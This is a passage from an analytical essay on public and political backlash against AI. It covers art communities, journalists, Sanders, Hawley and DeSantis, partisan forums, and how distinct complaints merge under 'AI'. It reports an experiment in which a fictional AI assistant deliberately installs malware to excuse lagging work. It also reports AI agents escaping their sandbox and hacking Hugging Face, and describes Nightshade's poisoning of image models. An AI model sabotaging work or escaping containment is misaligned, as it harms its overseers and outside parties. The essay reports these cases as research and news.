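While the courts deliberated, art communities made their own rules. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) sorts Reddit forums into four types by their rules on AI art. Some forums ban AI images completely, and their moderators remove offending posts and may expel the poster. Others allow AI images under conditions, such as one post per user per week, or forbid debates about whether AI art is art. A third group is for AI art. The rest have no explicit rule.

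Someone has to decide who has broken rules like these. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes a community in which people commission drawings for birthdays or social media avatars, often of characters they have invented. Members judge suspected AI users in an "AI duidu", where the accused may have to show that they can draw the picture live. Members disagree about what counts as using AI, and only some accept it for gathering ideas or as a reference for a pose.

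The same community shows how a grievance about work can turn into a public position on AI. Its members' main worry, a fairly narrow one, was that someone would sell them a generated picture as the product of hours of drawing by hand. Yet they expected artists to oppose AI in public. An artist who depends on commissions has good reason to do so, whatever she thinks in private.

Some artists behave differently in private. Most of the novice artists in *Confrontation or Acceptance* (2024) tried AI on their own but avoided showing the results or discussing them with other artists, while readily criticizing bad AI art. One said that clients paid less for AI-assisted work because it took less time. These interviews covered small groups, so they don't show how common the pattern is, but they suggest that members of online art forums are less unanimous than the forums make them seem.

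Suspicion of AI use can also be out of proportion to how much AI is used. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that openly labelled AI pictures made up well under 1% of image posts in the art forums it covered through 2023, and that accusations of AI use persisted even as such posts became rarer. Labelled posts may not show the full extent of AI use, because some people don't disclose it. Earlier researchers had found undisclosed AI pictures on DeviantArt, which requires users to disclose AI.

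People who enjoy AI art have built their own spaces in response. On the Reddit forum r/aiArt, users are not allowed to question whether someone made an image with AI, and r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated images. Defenders argue that with generators, people can make pictures even if they never had the time, training or physical ability to draw. The 2024 Reddit study cites some evidence for this from Zhou and Lee, who found that generative AI had broadened participation and success among artists on one platform. Opponents can accept that finding and still object, because illustrators who sell pictures fear having more people make them.

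Some artists try to make their work useless for training AI. Researchers at the University of Chicago built two free programs for this. Glaze slightly changes a picture's pixels so that a person sees little difference but a model trained on it learns the wrong style. Nightshade tries to damage the model. It might alter pictures of dogs so that a model registers them as cats. If enough of these pictures end up in the training data, people who ask the model for a dog will start to get something like a cat. Other researchers have since found ways to detect and remove such changes, so artists can't rely on them for long.

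Customers have more power over companies that need their goodwill. In January 2024 the publisher of the card game *Magic: The Gathering* insisted that a human had made one of its advertisements. After fans pointed out odd details, it admitted that parts came from AI. A well-known artist stopped working with the company over the affair. In 2022 readers had attacked the science fiction publisher Tor for an AI-generated image on a book cover, but Tor kept the cover. The music store Bandcamp banned AI music in January 2026.

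Hostility toward AI has spread well beyond art through slang. "Slop" is a judgment on what AI produces, so someone who uses the word could still like a good AI picture, whereas "clanker" is an insult to the machine itself. Soldiers in *Star Wars* use "clanker" for enemy robots, and in 2025 people began to apply it to delivery robots and chatbots. Some of the memes that use it mimic historical discrimination against Black Americans. That summer, Senator Ruben Gallego used the word to promote a bill that would let customer service callers ask for a human.

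### Journalists as workers and as reporters

Journalists have much the same grievances as illustrators. AI companies trained models on their articles, and chatbots can now answer questions that used to send readers to a newspaper's website. Journalists also write the stories from which many people learn about AI, so their view of it may have outsized influence.

Journalists' unions have followed the screenwriters' example. In late 2025 the NewsGuild, the largest union of American journalists, began a campaign called "News Not Slop". Around the same time, an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken its contract with its journalists by introducing AI tools without the required notice or human oversight. One of the tools had published automated summaries of live political events. The journalists won this dispute over working conditions without any new law.

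Their employers have been less consistent. News Corp licensed its articles to OpenAI in 2024, and a few months later its subsidiary Dow Jones sued Perplexity, an AI search company. The New York Times is suing OpenAI but has licensed its work to Amazon. When The Atlantic and Vox Media signed with OpenAI in May 2024, their unions complained that management had not consulted them. Like Disney, these publishers want AI companies to pay. Their reporters may care more about whether a chatbot will replace them, which a licensing fee paid to the publisher doesn't prevent.

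Some writers focus on the workers' case against AI. Brian Merchant, a former technology columnist for the *Los Angeles Times*, wrote *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Merchant argues that they were fighting factory owners who used technology to cut wages and replace skilled workers, not opposing technology itself. In a newsletter of the same name, he collects accounts from translators, illustrators and others who say AI has cost them work, and he treats talk of all-powerful AI largely as marketing. He thus connects individual losses, such as an illustrator's lost commissions, to a general theory of who benefits from automation. Merchant is open about his sympathies, so readers can assess his work more easily than that of a reporter who doesn't mention their employer's lawsuit over AI.

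Journalists' stake in AI may affect how they cover it. A reporter who fears for her job may notice AI's failures more readily, and editors know which companies their publisher is suing. But newsrooms try to keep business decisions separate from reporting, and The Times discloses its lawsuit against OpenAI when it writes about the company. Even after signing a licensing deal with OpenAI, The Atlantic published an article by one of its own editors that called the deal a devil's bargain.

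To measure how lawsuits affect coverage, researchers would have to compare outlets that sued AI companies with outlets that licensed content to them, before and after they did so. Suppose 30% of AI articles in both groups were critical at first, and the share later rose to 50% at the outlets that sued and 45% at those that licensed. At most five points of the 20-point rise could then come from the lawsuits. Even those five points might have another cause, since a publisher that was already hostile to AI is more likely to sue. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like this, so the claim that lawsuits have made the press more critical of AI remains a guess.

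In 2018, before any of these suits, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were about the industry's products and announcements. If reporters have since become more critical, some of that change may be better journalism. The public also grew more concerned at the same time, for its own reasons. The jump in concern that Pew recorded between 2022 and 2023 came at about the time of the artists' protest, the first lawsuits and the Hollywood strikes, but it also followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave millions of people a chance to form an opinion of AI without reading about it.

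## How the political left and right explain the threat from AI

Politicians on the left and right explain the threat from AI differently, even when they use the same evidence. In 2026 Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, and Josh Hawley, the Republican senator from Missouri, both quoted Bill Gates as predicting that humans wouldn't be needed "for most things". In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders asked how people without jobs would support their families. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley called the same prospect "a crisis of meaning".

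### Family, faith and work on the right

Hawley calls work a vocation in the Puritan religious sense, through which people support a family and earn a place in their community. Some technology executives propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but Hawley thinks that paying a man to do nothing would make his problem worse. On safety, Hawley writes mainly about chatbots that children use in their bedrooms. Under his GUARD Act, companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots made sexual advances to children or encouraged them to hurt themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026.

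Hawley had made a broader argument in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. He spoke against transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits. He said this ideal rejects the worth of the common man, and that the AI revolution entrenches people who are already the most powerful in the world, according to his office's *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025).

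Other speakers went further. Rachel Bovard, a conservative activist, compared transhumanism to the serpent's promise in Genesis that people would be "as gods". Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, called for a holy war against AI developers, whom he described as traitors to the nation and a threat to children. But Miller already belonged to the AI safety community, so his speech isn't evidence that that community's ideas have spread on the right.

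Steve Bannon also talks about AI in religious terms. "We are summoning the demon," he told Jon Stokes for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026). Bannon considers AI the central issue of our time and asks whether "tech bros" or the American people will run the country. Stokes, who co-founded a company that builds AI writing tools, accepts only some of the populists' complaints. He expects AI to take many junior jobs, but he calls the worry about data centers' water use "essentially fake" because American golf courses use about 30 times as much.

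Conservatives' older quarrel with Big Tech about censorship now extends to chatbots. Companies finish training a chatbot by paying people to rate its answers. Stokes complains that this lets a small, unelected and mostly secular group settle moral questions for everyone else, and he cites Google's Gemini, which would not draw white people at launch. A company could resolve this complaint by training a chatbot to express conservative opinions, but that chatbot would be no easier to control. Bovard supports AI in healthcare and transportation and wants the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries, so she isn't asking for a halt either.

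Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, makes a more practical case. Politico's *'We have to reject that with every fiber of our being'* (2025) described his opposition as having little to do with "woke" ideology and far more with lost work and economic disruption. At a press conference covered in Florida Phoenix's *'Age of darkness and deceit'* (2025), he proposed an "AI bill of rights" that would let parents see their children's conversations with chatbots, stop utilities from charging residents to subsidize data centers, and allow local governments to refuse them. A mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after using a companion chatbot also spoke. The following month DeSantis told Florida lawmakers that AI posed "real perils for children and parents", according to Insurance Journal's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers* (2026).

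### Billionaires, surveillance and climate on the left

Sanders is most concerned with who owns AI. In his spring 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article, he accuses Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison of investing in AI to expand their wealth and power. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* notes that he had already named most of these men in his speeches against oligarchy the year before. Later in the article, he discusses lost jobs, lonely teenagers with AI companions, surveillance, deepfakes, electricity bills and the climate. He mentions extinction last, citing warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

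In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centers until the country had strong safeguards. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, the safeguards would have to ensure that AI is safe, workers share its economic gains, and it doesn't raise utility prices or destroy the environment. A safety advocate might care only about the first condition, but construction couldn't resume until the government had met all of them. Ocasio-Cortez also objected that ICE had worked with AI companies to surveil Americans, a complaint that Hawley and DeSantis don't make.

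She spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", apparently meaning social damage in general. DeSantis has warned that deepfakes and manipulation could cause "a potential existential crisis for self-government", and Bovard calls transhumanism an existential threat to human dignity. Safety advocates use "existential" much more narrowly, so they could easily overestimate how many politicians share their fear.

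Other Democrats have been more cautious than Sanders. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August on the responses of likely presidential candidates to his call for a pause. Aides to Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers cover their own energy costs. At an event with Sanders in California, Representative Ro Khanna opposed a data center moratorium and talked of steering AI instead, according to *‘Slow this thing down’*. But in September 2026 he called for a pause on AI that can improve itself (Common Dreams, 2026). Such a pause would address the fear of losing control of AI much more directly than rules about who pays for electricity.

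### AI populism, or just populism?

Hawley and Sanders both believe that a few rich people are making decisions that belong to the public. The journalist Jasmine Sun defined AI populism in *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". On this account, populists object to a change that they think billionaires are forcing on them, rather than weighing up whether a chatbot is useful or a driverless taxi is safe.

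Sun uses this to explain why people support measures that specialists consider pointless. A ban on data centers may only move construction to another country, but most people don't know anyone at an AI company and have no way to influence what it does except by pushing for such measures, for example at a town council meeting.

Sun also argues that most people now entering the debate care less about AI itself than about how it affects what they already believe. They see AI as a reason for policies they wanted anyway. For Sanders, those might be single-payer healthcare or a tax on billionaires, and for the Pentagon, more control over private companies.

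Brian Merchant, the historian of the Luddites, doubts that this is a new worldview. The Substack essay *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes him as writing in May 2026 that AI populism is just "populism", because people see AI as making an already unequal system worse. The essay argues that people are angry because elites in English-speaking countries have, since about 1980, taken most of the benefits of economic change and left workers with the costs. It says Chinese people are more cheerful about AI, despite high youth unemployment, because their leaders have raised living standards and they expect to share in the benefits. If this is right, AI is incidental to the backlash, and sharing its profits fairly would calm much of the anger.

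The comparison with China is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticize official policy. Hawley is a more serious problem for the theory, because he distrusts the same billionaires but would reject the income floor that the essay recommends. Distrust of elites explains whom people blame better than it explains their complaints, since a share of the profits wouldn't satisfy an artist who refuses to license her work at any price, or parents who are afraid of what a chatbot might tell their child.

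Like these critics, Sun thinks that anti-elite feeling is turning into anger at AI billionaires, and wants a "grand bargain" that redistributes the gains from AI. On either account, much of the hostility would remain even if engineers learned to control AI perfectly, because the same people would still own it.

### What people write on partisan forums

On October 1, 2026, a user of the conservative forum Free Republic posted Daniel Greenfield's *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* (2026). Greenfield agrees that there are good reasons to worry about AI, but he spends most of the essay attacking its opponents. He objects to Sanders holding an AI safety event with Chinese professors, and to Sanders and Bannon both taking part in the Pro-Human Assembly, a gathering under the auspices of the Future of Life Institute. Some campaigners want a treaty with China and a global authority over AI,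 and Greenfield fears that such an authority would end up controlling speech. Stokes also worries about censorship, but by AI companies, so conservatives can use the same concern to argue for or against regulation.

The user who posted the essay complained that apparent leftist trolls always turn up in threads about AI. Another user replied that pausing data centers for a while would seem reasonable "if one likes electricity". Even this short thread contained both hostility to AI safety groups and support for a measure that Sanders favors.

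Some people on the left also agreed with a political opponent. On December 27, 2025, users of the left-leaning forum Democratic Underground discussed Politico's article about DeSantis, and one wrote, "Damn! I agree with DeSantis!" Another said that "tech bros" had never cared about humanity, while a third thought AI might help solve medical problems. Users complained about electricity, water, money and false answers, but nobody mentioned an AI system escaping human control.

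For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts written in 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities existed to oppose, support or debate AI, and the other four were general forums such as r/ChatGPT. The researchers used a language model, checked against human judgments, to find toxic posts, meaning ones rude or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave. It labelled 30.0% of posts in those 21 communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general forums.

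In the general forums, 67.5% of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies, while in the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI. Zhang and colleagues left out images and comments, which may be more or less toxic than the posts.

Few of the 15 anti-AI communities seem to be mainly about catastrophe. Most have names that refer to art, slop or their opponents. r/AIDangers, whose name comes closest to safety advocates' concerns, had 3,855 posts, about 3% of the anti-AI total. Names are only a rough indication, since people can discuss extinction in any community.

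Reddit users are also critical of particular chatbots. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) classed 38% of posts about these chatbots as negative and 20% as positive. But between late 2023 and late 2025, the positive share of posts about Anthropic rose from roughly 20% to 35%, while discussion of OpenAI and Google grew more negative. These users distinguish between companies, whereas Sun reports that many other people group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech".

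Users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, have a reputation for hating AI. Early in 2026 Bluesky's developers released Attie, an AI tool that helps people create their own feeds, and its account soon became the second-most-blocked on the network. That summer Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, interviewed 20 users of Bluesky and Mastodon, another decentralized network, about seven uses of AI, from correcting a post's grammar to choosing what appears in a feed. Participants' answers depended on the use and how it was introduced, rather than on simple support for or opposition to AI. Twenty volunteers can't represent either network, but their answers show that a person who blocks Attie could still accept other uses of AI.

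There is less evidence about Instagram. After the attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, Sun wrote that most AI safety intellectuals had condemned them but the reaction on Instagram "was different". Sun didn't count the responses, so it is unclear whether approval of the violence was common there or just easy to find.

Posts like these show which arguments partisans use, and that some partisans notice when they agree with the other side, but not how many people hold a view. In the 38.5 million Bluesky posts that *Echoes in the Sky* (2026) covered, the average account had written 28, but the standard deviation was 256, so a small number of accounts must have posted far more than the rest. A network's users can also differ from the public, and earlier research cited in the study found that Bluesky's users lean left. Someone who read only Greenfield's essay might not guess that about half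 of Republicans are more concerned than excited about AI.

### Will the parties split over AI?

So far, a politician's party has been a poor guide to their position on data centers. Teirstein and Yoder (2026) report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that 70% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area. The figure is 75% among Democrats, so a clear majority of other Americans must also be opposed. In June 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a strong supporter of Trump, urged lawmakers to regulate the industry aggressively. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, wouldn't say whether she would sign a one-year moratorium.

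Fortune (2026) reported that two candidates for governor of Florida, the far-right Republican James Fishback and the leading Democrat, David Jolly, opposed data centers. Some voters have also set party aside. Bart Snyder, an Indiana farmer and Trump supporter, sued to stop a data center near his home. "If you're against data centers, we'll join forces," he said in the Miami Herald's *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*.

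The parties have cooperated on other AI issues too. The committee vote on Hawley's GUARD Act was unanimous, and all but one senator voted against the state-law moratorium. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026) reports that Hawley attacked AI companies at the Teamsters union's convention in June 2026 and supported the union's main legislative priorities. Even the White House was divided. Perrotta (2026), in *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*, quotes a correspondent who counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention on AI, three of them united against the investors who want to speed up AI.

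Some people in AI safety worry that partisan sponsors will destroy this agreement. Voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust and reject the views of those they dislike. If Sanders becomes the best-known opponent of AI, Republicans may decide that opposing AI is a socialist cause. Greenfield already treats Sanders's involvement as a reason for suspicion. He also compares the warnings about AI to those about global warming, an issue on which the parties split.

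Party leaders can also block a bill without changing voters' minds. The Florida Senate overwhelmingly approved DeSantis's AI bill of rights, but the House, which Republicans also controlled, never took it up. Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026) attributes this largely to Speaker Daniel Perez, who sided with Trump's call for a single federal framework. DeSantis predicted that voters would ask why lawmakers were "siding with big tech", but the House also left the bill out of its special session, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Session Won't Include AI, Vaccine Bills* (2026). Perez had often feuded with DeSantis, so loyalty to Trump may not fully explain the House's inaction. Washington Examiner's *Trump and DeSantis lock horns in GOP split over AI* reports that most Republicans in Congress share Trump's preference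 for light federal rules, though Republican lawmakers in Tennessee, Nebraska and other states have considered their own AI rules.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong on November 30, 2026, the writer "garrison" argued that the fear of partisan sponsors is mistaken. The central claim is that when a politician takes up a popular issue, the politician looks better and the issue doesn't look worse. Trump backed down on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism because both policies were unpopular. Republican criticism of Biden's border policy didn't make him want a looser one. When Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, right-wing users shared his post with comments like "Bernie sucks, but this is based" ("based" is slang for admirable).

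Trump will probably be president for two more years, and garrison thinks Trump may be the only person whose support is necessary and sufficient for a freeze on frontier AI. The best way to win his support is to make the issue much more prominent, which means reaching large audiences, many of them partisan. Donors should therefore fund groups on both the left and the right, as corporations do.

These examples don't show that the same approach would work for AI. Stocks had fallen sharply after Trump announced his tariffs, so backing down pleased investors as well as voters. A freeze on AI would probably make stocks fall, and garrison admits that Trump would be extremely hard to persuade. The argument also applies only to measures that are already popular. Most Americans want rules for AI companies, but far fewer want the companies to stop developing powerful systems.

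Polls give Garrison some support. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were about as concerned about AI in June 2026 as they had been a year earlier, although Sanders had taken up the issue in the meantime. Other events could have hidden an effect, but the surveys show no sign that Sanders made Republicans less worried. However, Republicans are much less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction from AI, whereas majorities of both parties see a high risk to jobs. If AI becomes a partisan issue, safety advocates may lose Republican support for preventing extinction well before unions lose it for protecting jobs.

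## How separate complaints merge into opposition to "AI"

Voters, campaigners and lawmakers discuss both job losses to machines and the loss of control over a superintelligent machine as dangers of "AI", though the two are very different. The word also covers chatbots, image generators, facial recognition cameras, and the data centers that run these programs. People conflate these things in three steps. They use one word for all of them, then apply a complaint about one to the others, and finally judge a remedy for one as if it were meant to fix everything.

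Protesters object to many different things under the name "AI". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) mentions an attack on Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, where vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls. Posters at anti-AI protests have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use.

### How one system's failure counts against the rest

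Longoni, Cian and Kyung found in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) that people generalize more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In one, participants read about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care hours fell from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had cut her hours, and half that a person had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm or person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

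Knowing about AI didn't make people generalize less. Technology workers showed a similar gap between algorithms and people, and in another experiment people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge generalized as much as people who scored badly. But the gap almost disappeared when the researchers told participants that different states' algorithms had little in common.

The Kentucky algorithm did the same work as the Arkansas one, so expecting similar mistakes was fairly reasonable. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, asked 684 people about much broader groups. Participants read about an assistant named Ezal who deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. They thought worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but not of humans in general when Ezal was human. Both teams measured reactions immediately after people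 read a short text, so the experiments don't show that someone annoyed by AI pictures will come to oppose medical software.

Artists originally complained about image generators, but their complaint may have grown into opposition to AI in general. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI and 85% refused to use it. Adobe's much larger survey found that most creators did use it, so the 2026 study may have reached mainly opponents of AI.

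Praise for one kind of AI can also improve the reputation of other kinds, which helps companies. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the most useful programs for climate research are mostly small predictive ones, while the data centers are being built for language models that use vastly more energy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which favorable messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies.

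A remedy for one complaint can also be presented as a remedy for others. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March, would halt data center construction, but Senator Sanders's office presented it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, she also complained about sexually explicit deepfakes, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Halting construction would immediately give people who live near a proposed site what they want, but it wouldn't remove any deepfakes, because the programs that make them already run in existing buildings. A resident could therefore reasonably call the moratorium a success while a victim of deepfakes could reasonably call it useless.

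### Luccioni and LaCroix's argument

Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental costs, and Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, share many of the protesters' grievances. In their November 2026 paper they argue that protest against "AI" nevertheless helps the companies that sell it. They begin with three ways in which the word is indeterminate:

- Referential indeterminacy means that the word has no fixed class of objects. A speaker can move from a chatbot to a data center to an imaginary superintelligence without noticing.
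- Conceptual indeterminacy means that people don't agree on what qualifies as AI. South Korean law emphasizes the imitation of human thought, while European law emphasizes a system's autonomy and its ability to make predictions and decisions.
- Ontological indeterminacy means that the things we call AI may have no common nature. History, institutions and marketing hold the category together.

One kind of problem can exist without another. If every government defined AI as software that learns from data, that would solve the conceptual problem, but a spam filter and a chatbot might still have little in common.

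Calling a product "AI" also praises it by suggesting that it is sophisticated, intelligent and perhaps able to act by itself. Luccioni and LaCroix think that opponents who talk about AI as one powerful, independent agent are accepting the companies' own description of their products.

They then compare fear of AI to a moral panic, a term from the sociologist Stanley Cohen. In Cohen's account, newspapers exaggerate a minor incident, politicians and other public figures condemn the people involved as a threat to society's values, and experts propose solutions. The authorities respond with new laws or policing, which often outlast the panic. The targets usually belong to a marginal group.

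Luccioni and LaCroix call the panic about AI inverted because the people spreading the alarm are the chief executives, scientists and investors of the leading AI companies, and the target is an imaginary, all-powerful version of those companies' own software. The companies gain in several ways. Claiming that their product could destroy civilization makes it seem powerful and therefore valuable. Expensive licensing rules may keep out smaller competitors. And if a system "goes rogue", the public may blame the system instead of the company that failed to secure it.

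In their view, the panic also pushes aside arguments about electricity, labor and data ownership, and any policy meant to govern "AI" as a whole is bound to fail. They want people to name the particular technology they object to. They also want governments to apply existing laws on negligence, competition and consumer protection, and to write new laws for specific uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

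### Does the argument hold up?

The claim about policy is the weakest. Lawmakers can use a vague word in a bill's title and precise ones in its text. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that anyone can check. Luccioni and LaCroix object that this threshold became outdated almost at once, but regulators can update it. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves praise the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, because governments amended it as the science improved.

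They don't measure how much protest contributes to hype, and some of their examples suggest that it hurts the companies. For example, they list San Francisco, New York State and Thailand among the places that have halted data center construction. Senator Bernie Sanders has also used executives' warnings against them. When his office announced the moratorium bill, it quoted Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on slowing AI down.

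Executives' warnings don't seem to persuade everyone. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found warnings from Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants also doubted many of the promised miracles in health, food and the economy. The groups were small, and Engagious doesn't name a sponsor, but worry about AI evidently didn't make the participants more receptive to hype.

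Showing that catastrophic risk is inflated requires evidence about AI, but Luccioni and LaCroix mostly provide evidence about motives, and a company can profit from a true warning. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) has the same weakness when it describes the extinction thesis as a distraction inflated by a financial bubble. Even if investors paid too much for computers, the systems running on them could still be dangerous.

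Some of their evidence about what AI can do is also out of date. They cite an experiment in which programmers expected AI tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer with them. The tools dated from early 2025, and AI models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped the closed environment where the company was running them and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Engagious rewrote its messages around this incident and dropped the executives' warnings. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and a danger that had sounded like conjecture now seemed plausible to them. Luccioni and LaCroix think OpenAI is presenting its own security failure as the strange behavior of a machine. They are right that OpenAI should answer for it. But the agents still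 escaped, and if a leading company is careless about security, there is more reason to worry about its next system. The incident makes loss of control more credible, but a break-in at one website is far from human extinction and doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

Experts take such dangers seriously, but they don't agree that these are the main ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities were chosen by 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

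### What a lawmaker hears when people ask for "safety"

Suppose three people ask a senator for AI safety. A scientist wants companies to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon. A civil rights lawyer wants audits of software that may discriminate against Black job applicants. A mother wants chatbots to stop discussing suicide with teenagers. The senator can promise all three to support AI safety and then do only what is easiest. That will probably be something for the mother, since few politicians want to vote against protecting children.

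Another option is to put everything in one bill. In March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, introduced the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which is 291 pages long (Fox Rothschild, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation*, 2026). According to a summary from Blackburn's office, AI developers would have to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and large frontier developers would also need plans for managing catastrophic risk. These large developers would report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the National Law Review.

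The bill also covers bias, but in a different sense from the civil rights lawyer's. MeriTalk reports that federal agencies would have to write standards for "unbiased AI" into their contracts, following an order from President Trump. The administration uses the term for systems that don't favor "ideological dogmas". "Accountability" also varies in meaning. According to Gage, the AI Safety faction uses it for tests of models, and AI Populists use it for antitrust cases and subpoenas.

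In a bill this broad, support for child protection might help pass rules on catastrophic risk that couldn't pass alone. But the child-safety provisions also bring those rules new opponents. ITIF, a technology think tank, complains in *AI and Kids Safety Need Separate Solutions Not New Problems* (2026) that some of these provisions have little to do with AI, including age checks for chatbots and the repeal of Section 230, the law that limits websites' liability for what their users post. Even groups that want to protect children disagree about age checks. Gage notes that Fairplay and Encode support them, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, regards them as an identity checkpoint for the internet. A senator who agrees with the Electronic Frontier Foundation might vote against the whole bill, including its rules on catastrophic risk.

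### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

People conflate the separate dangers of AI, but critics of AI safety often complain that these dangers compete for attention. *Big bang, low bar* examines a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, reading about extinction should make a person less concerned about biased software or lost jobs.

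*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

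The headlines about extinction made people take extinction more seriously. On a five-point scale, people who saw them rated AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher than the control group did in February, and 0.25 points higher in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed opinions of present harms. The p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested 69 hypotheses, and some would probably have looked true by chance.

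| Opinion of present harms | Scale | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing them | 1–5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| They are likely within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Their impact would be significant | 1–10 | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in May suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. It didn't recur in June, when there were more participants. In every group that month, people considered AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

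No other team appears to have repeated the experiments. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result and argues that people who worry about one danger of AI usually worry about others too. Luccioni and LaCroix repeat the distraction charge in their 2026 paper without citing the experiments.

The experiments don't test whether warnings about extinction distract institutions from the harms AI already causes. Participants could raise every rating at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on bioweapons can't spend the same afternoon on hiring software. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding counts against distraction in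 individuals but not in institutions, where funding and regulators' attention are limited. Testing for distraction in institutions would require comparing how much time and money governments and foundations gave to each kind of harm before and after extinction became a popular subject in 2023. Even a clear shift wouldn't prove that they had made a mistake, because how much attention a catastrophe deserves depends partly on how likely it is.

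### The case that the harms have one cause

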